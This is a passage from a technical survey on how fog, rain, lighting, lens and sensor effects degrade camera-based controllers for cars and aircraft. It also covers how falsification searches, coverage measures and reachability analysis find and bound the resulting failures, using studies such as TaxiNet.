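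Narasimhan and Nayar (2000) tested one consequence of the fog formula in *Chromatic Framework for Vision in Bad Weather*. If every pixel mixes the scene's colour with the fog's colour, then the colours of one scene point under several fog densities must lie in a plane in red-green-blue space. They photographed one scene under three foggy conditions and another under three hazy ones, and the measured colours deviated from such planes by 0.25 and 0.31 degrees on average. This supports the mixing, but doesn't test whether $t$ falls exponentially with distance. Before fitting the planes, they corrected the images so that pixel values were proportional to light. Pixel values in ordinary image files aren't, so code that applies the formula directly to values between 0 and 255 produces a somewhat different fog.

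Lee and Shang (2016), in *Visibility*, accept the law for fine detail but argue that it fails for large objects a few hundred metres away or closer. Light from the rest of a lorry partly replaces the light scattered out of the line of sight to its middle, so the lorry loses contrast more slowly than the law predicts, although its edges and lettering fade at the predicted rate. Their argument concerns human eyes and rests on theory and on photographs of Beijing in a dust storm, but the scattering is the same for a camera. The law may therefore be about right for a painted line but underestimate a vehicle's contrast. It also leaves edges sharp, while real fog blurs them.

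*SynFog* (2024) provides more direct evidence from a fog chamber. Researchers photographed an indoor scene every second as the fog cleared, measured the fog's density with a laser, and built a matching virtual chamber. Images made by simulating the whole imaging process resembled the photographs more closely than images made with the standard formula. The difference might be smaller outdoors, because the formula assumes even lighting along the line of sight, which lamps in a small room don't provide.

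Night breaks that assumption too. Narasimhan and Nayar reason that without daylight there is no airlight, so the fog only dims the lamps. For a lamp of intensity $I_0$, the light reaching the camera follows Allard's law,

$$E = \frac{I_0 \exp(-\beta r)}{r^2}.$$

In clear air, a runway light at 100 m delivers a quarter as much light to the camera as one at 50 m. In fog with 100 m visibility (5% convention), it delivers about an eighteenth. At night, a car's headlamps light up the fog in front of the camera, creating airlight that is brightest where the beams point. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) notes that researchers have built separate models for night haze because the lighting varies across the scene. An engineer therefore can't turn a daytime fog model into a night one just by lowering $A$.

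### Rain and snow

Rain is harder to model than fog because individual drops are visible. *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (Halder, Lalonde and de Charette, 2019) uses drops 0.1 to 10 mm across that fall at up to 10 m/s. It measures rain intensity by the rainfall rate $R$, where about 10 mm per hour is moderate and more than 50 is heavy. Rates above 200 usually last only a few minutes outside the tropics.

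They split the drops by their size in the image. With their camera, in rain of 50 mm per hour, only 1.24% of drops cover a pixel or more. The others merge into a fog-like veil with transmission

$$t = \exp(-0.312\,R^{0.67}\,d).$$

The paper doesn't state the unit of $d$, but only kilometres give sensible results. With $R = 50$, the veil then leaves 81% of the contrast at 50 m, so even heavy rain reduces contrast far less than a 100 m fog.

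Larger raindrops appear as streaks because they fall during the exposure. A drop falling at 10 m/s moves 2 cm in a 2 ms exposure and 5 cm in a 5 ms exposure. Each drop acts as a wide-angle lens with a 165-degree field of view that often includes bright sky, so streaks are easy to see against dark backgrounds but disappear against light ones. Nearly all the drops that appear as streaks are within 4 m of the camera.

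A streak's strength also depends on the camera. A drop 2 mm across, falling at 6.5 m/s, takes about 0.3 milliseconds to fall its own height, so it covers any one point for about 15% of a 2-millisecond exposure but only 3% of a 10-millisecond one. *When Does a Camera See Rain?* shows that choosing exposure time and depth of field suitably can reduce or even remove the visible rain without altering the rest of the scene. Any test has to vary rain rate and exposure together, because a shower in bright light with a short exposure may produce stronger streaks than a downpour at dusk.

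The direction of rain streaks can also matter. Hospach, Müller and Bringmann, in *Functional Safety of Sensor Systems in a Virtual Driving Environment*, varied the density and falling angle of simulated rain and found that a lane detector performed markedly worse when the rain fell straight down. Perhaps it detected vertical streaks as lane markings. A car's motion changes the apparent direction of the rain, so the problem could appear at some speeds and not others.

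Water on the lens and the road may do more harm than the drops in the air. *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (Tremblay, Halder et al., 2020) compared clear and rainy photographs from a driving dataset. The rainy photographs were gloomy and had blurred drops on the lens, but no falling rain was visible. Object-detection scores still fell by half or slightly more (the text and the table give different figures). The score for labelling each pixel by object type fell from 40.8% to 18.7%, though on only 25 clear and 25 rainy hand-labelled images.

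The blur of a lens drop follows from the geometry of focusing. For a lens of focal length $F$ and f-number $N$ focused at distance $s$, a point at distance $d$ spreads over a disc of diameter

$$c = \frac{|d - s|\,F^2}{d\,(s - F)\,N}.$$

With a 6 mm lens at f/2 focused at 6 m and pixels 5 micrometres wide, a raindrop 2 m away blurs over about one pixel, while a drop on a windscreen 5 cm away blurs over about 70. *M2GAN* (2021) reports that objects seen through such unfocused drops look larger and rounder, with contours that are hard to recognise. Lens drops are therefore an exception to the rule, stated in the refractive-distortions paper, that weather changes brightness but not geometry. Drops and dust on the lens also stay in place for many frames, whereas falling drops are new in each frame. Hospach and colleagues blend in each particle's colour according to how much of the light cone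 entering the lens it covers.

Wet roads can reflect the sky and headlamps into the camera. *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* models the wet surface as a film of water 0.53 mm deep that reflects according to the Fresnel equations, the standard formulas for reflection at a boundary. The paper applies them to a laser scanner, but they also hold for visible light. For a camera 1.5 m above a perfectly flat film, they predict that the surface reflects about 18% of the light at a point 5 m ahead and 73% at 30 m. The distant road then shows mostly reflected sky or headlamps, where the controller needs the markings to plan ahead. Real tarmac is rough and drains, so these figures are upper limits.

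Tremblay and colleagues' physical renderer draws rain streaks and haze but leaves out wetness and reflections. They therefore trained a neural network to translate dry photographs into rainy ones. The network adds the wet look but gives no control over the amount of rain, and in one image it drew the reflection of a pole that wasn't there. When people rated realism out of 1, real rain photographs scored 0.77, the translated images 0.68 and the physical ones 0.44. Combining the two methods scored 0.52 and restored control of the rainfall rate. At the same rainfall rate, errors in estimated depth were 80 to 100% higher on the combined images than on the purely physical ones. Tests that simulate only streaks and haze may therefore underestimate the difficulty of rainy conditions.

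Snowflakes fall more slowly than raindrops, so they appear as bright blobs with little streaking. Von Bernuth, Volk and Bringmann add them to real driving scenes in *Simulating Photo-realistic Snow and Fog on Existing Images*. Fang and colleagues draw $1000\iota$ flakes on a 64 × 64 pixel image, where $\iota$ is a severity from 0 to 1. Weather stations don't record $\iota$, so an engineer can't look up how often it exceeds 0.6 at a site, as they could for rainfall in millimetres per hour. Lying snow is a separate problem because it changes the scene itself by covering the markings.

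### Where a point lands in the picture

The mounting and the lens decide which pixel a ray reaches. The pinhole model ignores the width of the lens opening and treats every ray as a straight line through one point. A scene point $X$ metres to the right of the camera, $Y$ metres below it and $Z$ metres ahead lands at

$$u = u_0 + f\,\frac{X}{Z}, \qquad v = v_0 + f\,\frac{Y}{Z},$$

where $(u_0, v_0)$ is the centre of the image and $f$ is the focal length in pixels. The 6 mm lens above, with its small pixels, has $f = 1200$. A line 15 cm wide is then 36 pixels wide at 5 m and 6 pixels wide at 30 m.

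Real lenses distort the image. The simplest model of this distortion multiplies each point's offset from the centre by $1 + k_1\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the offset divided by $f$. With $k_1 = -0.1$, a point 600 pixels from the centre moves inwards by 15 pixels, while a point at the centre doesn't move. An error in $k_1$ therefore makes straight lines near the edges of the image curve, which a lane-following network may treat as a bend in the road.

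The angle of the mounting has the largest effect on distance. Suppose a camera sits 1.5 m above flat ground and the software works out how far away a point is from how far it appears below the horizon. A point 30 m ahead lies $\arctan(1.5/30)$, or 2.86 degrees, below the horizontal. If the camera has tipped up by 1 degree and the software still assumes that it is level, the point appears 3.86 degrees down, and the estimate is

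$$\frac{1.5}{\tan 3.86^\circ} \approx 22\ \text{m}.$$

If the camera has tipped down by 1 degree, a point 30 m away appears 1.86 degrees below the horizontal, and its estimated distance is about 46 m, which is 16 m too long. Tipping up by 1 degree makes the estimate 8 m too short, so a bracket that wobbles evenly about the correct angle still makes distances too long on average. The error grows roughly with the square of the distance. At 10 m it is little more than a metre either way, but at 86 m the downward-tipped camera sees the point on the horizon and the estimated distance is infinite.

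Overestimating the distance to an obstacle is the dangerous error for a braking car. Braking dips the car's nose, which makes the obstacle seem to move away as the car slows. A controller that relies on the estimate may then ease off the brake.

A sideways slip of the camera matters less in the TaxiNet example. If the camera turns by 1 degree, and the network's heading estimate is off by the full degree but its position estimate is correct, the steering law holds the aircraft where $0.74\,p$ balances $0.44$, about 0.6 m from the centreline. This meets both the 10 m and the 1.5 m standards, but uses 40% of the stricter limit.

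Test suites often imitate mounting errors by moving the finished image. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists image shift and rotation among its camera faults, along with dead pixels, noise, blur and colour changes. This works well for small angles, since a 1-degree pitch moves most of the picture by about 21 pixels. A single shift can't reproduce a change in mounting height, because lowering the camera by 5 cm moves a ground point 5 m away by 12 pixels and one 30 m away by only 2.

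### Exposure, gain, noise and blur

A sensor pixel collects electrons in proportion to the light falling on it and the exposure time. In a simple model, a pixel that should collect $n$ electrons returns

$$y = \text{clip}\big(g\,(n + \varepsilon)\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\; n + \sigma_r^2),$$

where $g$ is the gain, $\sigma_r$ is the noise of the electronics and "clip" cuts off values outside the sensor's range. The $n$ inside the variance comes from the light itself, which arrives in random bursts of photons. With $\sigma_r = 5$, a sunlit pixel that collects 10,000 electrons has 1% noise. At dusk the same pixel may collect 100 electrons, and then it has 11%.

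Raising the gain brightens the dusk picture but amplifies the noise equally. A tenfold longer exposure reduces the noise to about 3% but also makes motion blur ten times larger. During an exposure of $T$ seconds, a ground point at distance $Z$ ahead of a car moving at speed $s$ smears over about $f h s T/Z^2$ pixels, where $h$ is the camera's height and $f$ is its focal length in pixels. At 20 m/s and 10 milliseconds, this is 14 pixels at 5 m and less than half a pixel at 30 m. Turning at 20 degrees per second blurs the whole picture by about 4 pixels over the same exposure.

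Many cameras also have a rolling shutter, which reads the image row by row. If reading takes 20 milliseconds and the car is turning at 20 degrees per second, the car turns 0.4 degrees between the top row and the bottom one. At 20 pixels per degree, this shifts the bottom row by 8 pixels relative to the top, so an upright pole appears to lean.

Most cameras set exposure and gain automatically, which hides some changes in the weather. Tremblay and colleagues rescale each rainy image to the average brightness of the dry one, because a real camera compensates for the darker sky. After this compensation, the darker sky shows up as extra noise or blur. Automatic exposure usually takes several frames to settle, so the images from a camera leaving a tunnel depend on how bright the previous ones were. The state in the loop equation should then include the current exposure.

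Fang and colleagues use simpler versions of these effects. Their low-light images have the same noise in bright and dark areas, and their motion blur takes a new random direction in every frame, regardless of how the robot moves. This blur can stress a controller, but it doesn't reproduce the way fast turns degrade images.

Such degradations can still stop a real robot from working. Fang and colleagues tested a robot arm on putting a cube in a box and a cup on a coaster. In one condition they added motion blur to the camera images, and in another they dimmed the room lights and added noise. The arm's success rate fell from 100% to at most 10%. Repairing each frame before it reached the controller brought success back to between 75% and 95%, over 20 trials per task and condition. Because the second condition combined dim light with noise, it doesn't show how much dim light alone would have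 reduced success.

### Smooth, abrupt and random changes

A method that tests or computes at a few values of $e$ must also cover the values in between, and how the pixels change with $e$ determines whether it can.

| Variable | Response of a pixel | Suitable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Fog density | Smooth, with a known steepest slope | Bound the change between samples |
| Sun height | Smooth, but steep where a shadow edge passes | Small steps, or a model of the edges |
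| Camera angle, height, focal length | Steep at every edge in the scene | Geometric bounds, or very small steps |
| Lamps, wipers | Jumps | A separate case for each setting |
| Falling drops, flakes, sensor noise | Random, new in each frame | Probabilities, or a wide range |
| Drops or dust on the lens | Random, then nearly constant | One draw per run |

Fog is the easiest case. Under Koschmieder's law, a pixel's brightness changes with fog density $\beta$ at a rate of magnitude $|J - A|\, r \exp(-\beta r)$, and $r\exp(-\beta r)$ is at most $0.37/\beta$ at any distance $r$. No pixel can therefore change by more than about 1.2% of the brightness scale between densities of 0.030 and 0.031 per metre. A few hundred such steps cover a wide range of fog densities, with a guaranteed limit on how much any pixel changes within each step.

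Camera pitch is harder to sample than fog. Changing the pitch by a twentieth of a degree shifts the image by one pixel, which can turn a pixel at the edge of a white line from nearly black to nearly white. The change is continuous, because each pixel averages the light over its area, but it is so steep that samples would have to be about a thousandth of a degree apart to match the limit for fog. Geometry can help, because it can be used to work out which surfaces could appear in a pixel over a whole range of angles.

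These limits apply to the image, and the network may still turn a small image change into a large change in its command, as Julian and colleagues showed with pixel disturbances. A steering network can also react differently to fog from the formula and fog from a renderer, even when the density is the same.

Gaussian noise is hard to analyse in the worst case because it has no maximum size. If an engineer allows for four standard deviations of noise in each pixel value, about 14 of the 216,000 values in each TaxiNet image will still exceed that limit. The engineer must then either allow a wider range, which risks including images that are mostly noise, or accept a guarantee that holds only with high probability.

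## Searching simulated conditions for failures

In falsification, the engineer first decides which variables may change and over what ranges. A program called a sampler picks a value for each variable, the simulator renders what the camera would see, and the controller drives the robot until the run ends. The run is scored on how close it came to violating the requirement, and the sampler may use the score to choose the next conditions. The search can only find failures within the ranges the engineer chose.

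### Where the ranges come from

The ranges usually start from the operational design domain, or ODD, which lists the conditions the system was designed for. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), the international standard on ODDs for self-driving vehicles, sorts these conditions into three groups. Scenery is whatever stays in one place, such as roads and signs. Environmental conditions include weather, airborne particles and light. Dynamic elements are the traffic and the vehicle itself. Each attribute needs an objective measure. An earlier British specification, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), lists lux for light, millimetres per hour for rain and oktas (eighths of the sky) for cloud.

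Leaving detail out of an ODD makes its claim broader. If it lists rainfall without a limit, ISO takes it to include rain of every intensity, so a manufacturer whose car can handle only light rain has to state the limit of 2.5 mm per hour. The standard also calls for tests inside the ODD, across its boundary and outside it. At 2 mm per hour the car should drive normally, and at 3 mm per hour it should detect that it has left its ODD and hand over or stop safely. Such tests are hard to set up in X-Plane or CARLA because rain is a percentage there, and someone first has to work out how many millimetres per hour "30% rain" represents.

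Hawkins, in *Defining the operating environment*, gives bright, oblique sunlight as an example of a condition to include in the ODD because cameras may perform poorly in it. He suggests starting with coarse categories and refining them where the extra detail affects the vehicle. An ODD mainly describes the vehicle's surroundings, so the range for camera pitch has to come from elsewhere, such as the maintenance tolerance on the camera bracket.

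### Conditions that depend on each other

Weather, road type and time of day are linked, so a sampler that draws each one separately gets the frequencies of their combinations wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that fog may be confined to certain regions or seasons and that traffic is usually lighter at night. Suppose that at one site fog is present for 5% of daylight hours and the sun is below 10 degrees for 20% of them. Independent sampling would combine fog with a low sun in 1% of runs. If all the fog comes in the early morning, while the sun is low, the true share is 5%, and four-fifths of the sampled foggy runs combine fog with a higher sun, which never happens at that site.

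Fremont and colleagues sampled cloud and rain together in their TaxiNet tests. Two-thirds of the runs had no rain and used one of six cloud types, each equally likely. The rest had rain and used only cloud types that can produce it.

Such a rule is easy to write for two variables. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) argues that engineers can hardly define more complex links beforehand and should derive the permitted region from recorded data. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) suggests estimating a joint distribution, for example with a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of which variables influence which, with probabilities attached. Such a distribution doesn't reduce the number of variables to search. Following the data too closely is also risky, because a combination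 missing from two years of records may be impossible or just rare, and a search for failures should exclude only the impossible ones.

### Scoring a run

A pass or fail result gives a sampler little information for choosing which conditions to test next. Temporal logic, a notation for requirements about what must hold and when, allows a finer score called robustness. The score is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if the run violates it, and its magnitude shows by how much.

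In most of the TaxiNet tests by Fremont and colleagues, the aircraft had to come within 1.5 m of the centreline within 10 seconds and then stay there until the run ended at 30 seconds. With $p_x(t)$ for the aircraft's sideways position, the robustness is

$$\rho = \max_{0 \le \tau \le 10}\ \ \min_{\tau \le t \le 30} \big(1.5 - |p_x(t)|\big).$$

"Always" becomes a minimum over time and "eventually" becomes a maximum. A later $\tau$ leaves fewer moments at which the aircraft could be too far out, so the maximum is always at $\tau = 10$, and the score is the smallest margin between 10 and 30 seconds. An aircraft that strays at most 1.2 m in that period scores 0.3, and one that strays as far as 4 m scores −2.5.

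The score can mislead a search. If a requirement joins a limit in metres and a limit in degrees with "and", its score is the smaller of the two margins, so the choice of units partly determines which limit the search tries to violate. A run can also score well because the requirement never applied, as when a car that must stop for pedestrians encounters none. To avoid such wasted runs, *STADA* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) generates the starting scenes and their continuations from the temporal-logic requirement.

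The most serious problem is a flat score, which cannot guide the search towards failures. If the aircraft tracks the centreline perfectly until the light makes the network mistake another line for it, the score stays the same right up to the conditions that cause the failure.

### Choosing the next conditions

Random sampling doesn't use the score. It's slow to find rare failures, but its results are easy to interpret statistically. The Halton sampler doesn't use the score either, but it spreads its samples more evenly. Over a day from 6 am to 6 pm, it could sample noon, then 9 am and 3 pm, then 7.30 am, 1.30 pm, 10.30 am and 4.30 pm, so that each new sample falls in a gap left by earlier ones.

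Cross-entropy sampling uses the score to change the distribution it draws from. In its usual form, it runs a batch of samples, keeps the lowest-scoring ones, fits a new distribution to them and repeats. Fremont and colleagues applied it to a retrained version of TaxiNet. At first, each 200 m stretch of the 2,000 m runway had a 10% chance of containing the aircraft's starting point. After about 1,200 runs, the stretch from 1,400 to 1,600 m had about a 79% chance, the stretch before it 16% and the first 200 m of the runway 5%. The sampler had found where the network did worst, but it had almost stopped testing the rest of the runway.

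Bayesian optimisation builds a statistical model of the score from the runs so far. For any untried conditions, the model predicts a score $\mu$ with uncertainty $\sigma$. One common rule selects the conditions with the lowest $\mu - 2\sigma$. Suppose one candidate has a predicted score of 0.5 with an uncertainty of 0.1, and another has 0.9 with an uncertainty of 0.6. Their values are 0.3 and −0.3, so the rule selects the second, where a failure is more plausible. The method suits slow simulators and a few smoothly varying conditions. It works less well when the score changes abruptly, as it may when runway lamps come on.

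These samplers typically choose one set of conditions for a whole run. Adaptive stress testing chooses a disturbance $d_t$ at every time step and looks for the most likely sequence that ends in failure, which means maximising

$$\sum_t \log p(d_t)$$

over the failing sequences. A failure that needs five independent disturbances, each with a probability of 0.1, has a probability of one in 100,000. The search prefers it to a failure that needs a single disturbance with a probability of one in ten million. Julian and colleagues used this approach for the pixel disturbances that drove TaxiNet's relative off course. It also suits conditions that drift or change at every step, as long as the engineer can supply realistic probabilities for the changes.

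### What rare combinations cost

Suppose a controller fails only when the sun's height lies in a certain 5-degree band out of 90 and its direction in a certain 10-degree band out of 360. If the sampler draws both uniformly and independently, the chance that a run fails is

$$\frac{5}{90} \times \frac{10}{360} = \frac{1}{648}.$$

The search then needs about 650 runs on average to find a failure, or 5.4 hours if each run takes 30 seconds. An engineer who stops at that point has a 37% chance of having seen no failures. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 1,940 runs. If the failure also requires one particular cloud type out of six, the run counts and search time grow sixfold.

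A guided search can be much faster if the score gives it a lead. If a sun in the 5-degree height band lowers the score whatever its direction, the search can find the height in about 18 runs and then the direction in about 36 more. But if the score is flat outside the failing combination, a guided search has no advantage over a random one. (How this cost compares with reachability analysis depends on the number of variables, which matters for both.)

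### TaxiNet, VerifAI and Scenic

The 2020 study by Fremont and colleagues is an early example of applying the whole process to an industrial prototype. They described the conditions in Scenic, a programming language for scenes with random elements, and ran the search with VerifAI, a toolkit that contains the samplers and computes the scores. The search varied the aircraft's sideways position, distance along the runway and heading, as well as the cloud type, amount of rain and time of day. Boeing supplied the network but didn't tell the Berkeley researchers which images it had used for training, so they couldn't aim the search at known gaps.

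Random sampling was enough to find failures. In more than 4,000 runs, the aircraft met the requirement only 55.2% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time. Finding the causes was harder. Plotting the score against each variable showed that TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning. The aircraft also veered completely off the runway when it started between about 1,350 and 1,500 m along it, where another runway crosses and the markings disappear. The typical score there was around −30, which means the aircraft was more than 31 m from the centreline.

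The researchers ran the test in X-Plane with and without shadows to confirm that the aircraft's shadow caused the bad results on clear afternoons. They fixed the aircraft's position, kept the sky clear, and used the Halton sampler to spread out the times of day. Without shadows, the large swings in performance disappeared. This is much better evidence than the plots alone, because the time of day changes many things in the image and turning off only the shadows isolates their effect.

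They then retrained the network on images from the search's own conditions, keeping the number of images the same.

| Training images | Runs meeting the requirement | Runs leaving the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random samples | 82% | 3.9% |
| Halton samples | 83% | 0.6% |
| More images from the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

After retraining on random or Halton samples, the network performed consistently across the day and under each cloud type. With the extra images, the aircraft rarely left the runway at the intersection, but it still typically strayed by several metres there, and tracking got worse elsewhere.

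Simply adding failures to the training set didn't work well. Fremont and colleagues took the network trained on random samples and trained it further with 20% more images. More random images raised the success rate from 82% to 85%, images from the failures found by cross-entropy sampling left it at 82%, and images of the intersection alone lowered it to 73%. Each figure comes from a single trained network, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The tests used the same runway and conditions as the new training images, so they don't show how the network would perform at another airport. Fremont and colleagues say that failing 14% of the time is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system.

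### Five detectors and a stop sign

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (February 2026), Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues tested every combination of conditions on a coarse grid instead of searching. They drove a simulated car towards a stop sign in CARLA at a constant 30 mph and ran five object detectors (YOLOv8, YOLOv9, two versions of DETR, and RT-DETR) on the images. Cloud, rain and fog each had three levels from 0 to 67%. The sun had three directions and three heights, one of them 10 degrees below the horizon. With four levels of obstruction in front of or behind the sign, this gave $3^5 \times 4 = 972$ scenarios.

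A detector passed if its average confidence in the stop sign reached 0.75 before the car was 25.55 m from the sign, the stopping distance on a dry road, and stayed at or above that level. The grid combines each fog level with every combination of the other variables, in 324 scenarios, so any difference between the averages for two fog levels is due to fog, alone or in combination with other conditions. Fog and a low sun were the most harmful weather variables. For YOLOv8, for which the paper shows detailed results, denser fog lowered confidence at all four levels of obstruction.

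The individual cases need more cautious interpretation, because most of the delay in these examples comes from a parked ambulance that partly hides the sign. With the ambulance there, the detectors reached the threshold only within 13.55 m of the sign, even in clear daylight. With the same ambulance, rain at night reduced that distance to about 12.5 m, and cloud, rain, fog and darkness together reduced it to 11 to 12 m.

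A further 1,056 scenarios covered more extreme weather and more kinds of obstruction. The effect was larger in one pair with an altered stop sign, where average confidence at the stopping distance was about 0.40 under a high sun in clear air but only 0.02 in dense fog with the sun 10 degrees above the horizon. The paper attributes another failure to sun glare, although it lists the sun as 10 degrees below the horizon, where it can't shine into the lens.

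The pass criterion is also too lenient for wet roads. Vassilev and colleagues calculate that the car needs about 51 m to stop on wet asphalt, assuming a one-second reaction time and a friction coefficient of 0.25, yet they judge the rainy scenarios by the dry-road distance. In some rainy scenarios that passed, the car may therefore have recognised the sign too late to stop. The study also does not measure closed-loop failure, because the car keeps its speed whatever the detectors output. Detections were similarly late or unstable in two drives with a real car, but both drives tested the effect of a person partly hiding the sign, not the effect of weather.

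The researchers say the grid itself is a more fundamental limitation. Ten levels per weather variable instead of three would have required 400,000 scenarios, but three levels leave large gaps. If the failing combination of sun height and direction from the earlier example lay at a random place in the sky, this grid would have about a 1% chance of including it.

### Explaining a failure once found

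A failing run usually has many features that could have caused the failure. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, June 2026) describes a method that searches for the smallest set of features that is enough to reproduce the failure. In the paper's example, a simulated car with a neural controller crashes on a track full of obstacles. The method removes obstacles, reruns the simulation and checks whether the same crash still happens.

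Removing one obstacle may cause the car to hit another, so in this experiment two crashes count as the same if the car hits the same obstacle. The explanation may include only obstacles that the car's sensor observed before the crash.

Trying every subset finds the smallest explanation but takes up to $2^n$ runs for $n$ observed obstacles. The faster method first removes obstacles at random to estimate each one's responsibility. An obstacle scores 1 if removing it alone changes the outcome, and 1/2 if changing the outcome also requires removing one other obstacle. The method then adds obstacles back in order of responsibility until the crash recurs, and searches those obstacles for a smaller set that still reproduces it.

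Elimelech and colleagues compared the two methods on 32 crashes, eight each with 6, 9, 12 and 15 obstacles. Both methods found explanations of the same size, with a median of two or three obstacles. The faster method saved runs only in cluttered scenes. With 6 obstacles, it took a median of 237 runs, compared with 64 for the exhaustive search, because it spent 200 runs estimating responsibility. With 15 obstacles, it took a median of 399 runs, compared with 1,152 for the exhaustive search.

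The results don't transfer directly to weather and cameras. The car in the experiment uses a laser scanner, and the method holds global parameters such as the shape of the track fixed. Fog or sun height would count as a global parameter, so the method could attribute a failure to two obstacles in a given fog, but never to the fog itself. Including weather in the explanations would require a neutral value for each condition. Zero is an obvious choice for fog and rain, but no sun height is neutral. Removing the clouds while keeping the rain would also create impossible weather.

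The shadow test on TaxiNet is simpler. It switches off the shadows but leaves the sun in place, which removes one effect of the sun without the need to choose a neutral sun height. The test checks whether the shadow is *necessary* for the failure, whereas Elimelech and colleagues look for features that are *sufficient* and leave necessary ones for future work.

### When the search finds nothing

A search without a failure doesn't prove that the system is safe, but random runs can support a weaker claim about how often it fails. If the true failure probability is $p$, the chance of $n$ independent runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives, for large $n$,

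$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 4,000 random runs without a failure, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 0.075%. This bound holds only for the distribution the sampler drew from. This calculation doesn't apply to cross-entropy sampling or Bayesian optimisation, because their runs depend on earlier scores and don't follow the original distribution.

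For very rare failures, plain random sampling becomes impractical. Showing that a system fails less than once in ten million runs takes about 30 million runs without a failure, or 28 years of simulated driving at 30 seconds each. Importance sampling can reduce this number. It draws conditions from a distribution $Q$ that favours likely failures, then weights each failure by how much less often it would occur under the real distribution $P$:

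$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{run } i \text{ fails}]\ \frac{P(e_i)}{Q(e_i)}.$$

In the sun example, suppose $Q$ places half of all runs in the failing combination. Each failure then gets a weight of 1/324, so 50 failures in 100 runs give the correct estimate of 1/648. The estimate can be too low, however, if $Q$ rarely samples another region where the system fails. If the cross-entropy search on TaxiNet had supplied $Q$, only about 1% of the runs would have started outside the three stretches of runway where the search concentrated, and the estimate would have largely missed failures there.

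Coverage measures show which conditions the search has tested. The simplest one divides each parameter's range into bins and reports the share of possible bin combinations that contain at least one run. Even by this measure, full coverage can require many simulations. For a drone in a mine, Proma (2025), in *SCALOFT*, counts thousands of combinations of dust, light, airflow, wall material and other conditions, too many to simulate them all. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) likewise states that nobody can list every driving situation, and instead requires tests to cover all the essential ones.

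Tests can cover every bin and still miss a failure. If the sun's height and direction are each divided into three bins, nine runs can cover every combination. But each combination spans 30 by 120 degrees. If the robot fails only in a region 1/72 that size, nine random runs, one per combination, would find the failure less than 2% of the time.

*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) also checks whether the tests are representative by comparing the distribution of tested conditions with a target distribution. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two match, and Cramér's V, which measures association from 0 to 1. Representative tests are useful for estimating the probability of failure, but they include few rare conditions. If fog makes up 5% of operation, a test suite with 50% fog is unrepresentative but may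 be better for finding failures in fog. Engineers can use both kinds of test if they report the targeted search separately from the random runs.

An engineer can also check whether the search would have found a failure by repeating it, with the same number of runs, on a system with a known fault, such as the original TaxiNet with its sensitivity to shadows. If the search misses that fault, finding no failures in the retrained network is weak evidence that the network has none.

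## Computing the unsafe starting states under each condition

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, computes the backward reachable tube, which is the full set of starting states from which the vehicle reaches an unsafe state within a given time. A search for failures produces only a list of individual runs that failed. When the vehicle relies on a camera, the tube depends on the weather and the light, so comparing the tubes for two conditions shows which starting states are unsafe under each.

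### From distance to value

The computation begins with a function $l(x)$ that gives the signed distance to the unsafe set. It is positive while the vehicle is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For TaxiNet with the 10 m limit,

$$l(x) = 10 - |p_x|.$$

The value function $V(x,t)$ is the smallest distance over the rest of the run:

$$V(x,t) = \min_{t \le \tau \le T}\ l\big(\zeta(\tau)\big).$$

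Here $\zeta(\tau)$ is the state at time $\tau$ of an aircraft that is in state $x$ at time $t$ and follows its controller until the final time $T$. Like the robustness score in falsification, $V$ takes a minimum over time, but it is defined for every state rather than for a single run. The tube is the set of starting states with $V(x,0) \le 0$. A starting state is in the tube if the aircraft leaves the runway at any moment, even if it then returns.

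Suppose an aircraft cannot steer and drifts sideways at 0.5 m/s for 8 seconds. If it starts 8 m from the centreline and drifts outwards, it ends at 12 m, so the start has a value of −2 and is in the tube. If it starts 3 m out and drifts outwards, it ends at 7 m, so the start has a value of 3. If it starts 8 m out but drifts inwards, it is closest to the edge at the beginning, so the start has a value of 2.

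Finding $V$ straight from the definition would take one simulated run per start. The shortcut is to notice that the smallest distance from now on is either the present distance or the smallest distance from the next state on. For a short time step $\Delta$ and one fixed condition $e^*$,

$$V(x,t) = \min\big\{\,l(x),\ V\big(x + \Delta f(x, \hat\pi(x,e^*)),\ t+\Delta\big)\big\}.$$

As $\Delta$ shrinks, this becomes the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman variational inequality,

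$$\min\Big\{\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \nabla V \cdot f\big(x, \hat\pi(x, e^*)\big),\ \ l(x) - V(x,t)\Big\} = 0, \qquad V(x,T) = l(x).$$

The product $\nabla V \cdot f$, called the Hamiltonian, is the rate at which the vehicle's own motion changes the value. When the first term in the braces is zero, the worst moment is still to come and the value stays constant along the run, as with the aircraft drifting outwards. When the second term is zero, the worst moment is now, as with the aircraft drifting inwards.

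*Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) sets out the textbook form of reachability analysis, which assumes the best possible command from the controller at each instant and the worst possible disturbance, such as wind. TaxiNet's controller is already fixed, so there are no commands to optimise. Its backward reachable tube contains the starting states from which this controller fails, and a better controller might avoid failure from some of them.

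The tube also depends on the final time. Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, used a final time of 8 seconds, in which the aircraft covers about 40 m. A start outside their tube is safe for those 8 seconds, but the aircraft may still leave the runway later.

### One image for every grid state

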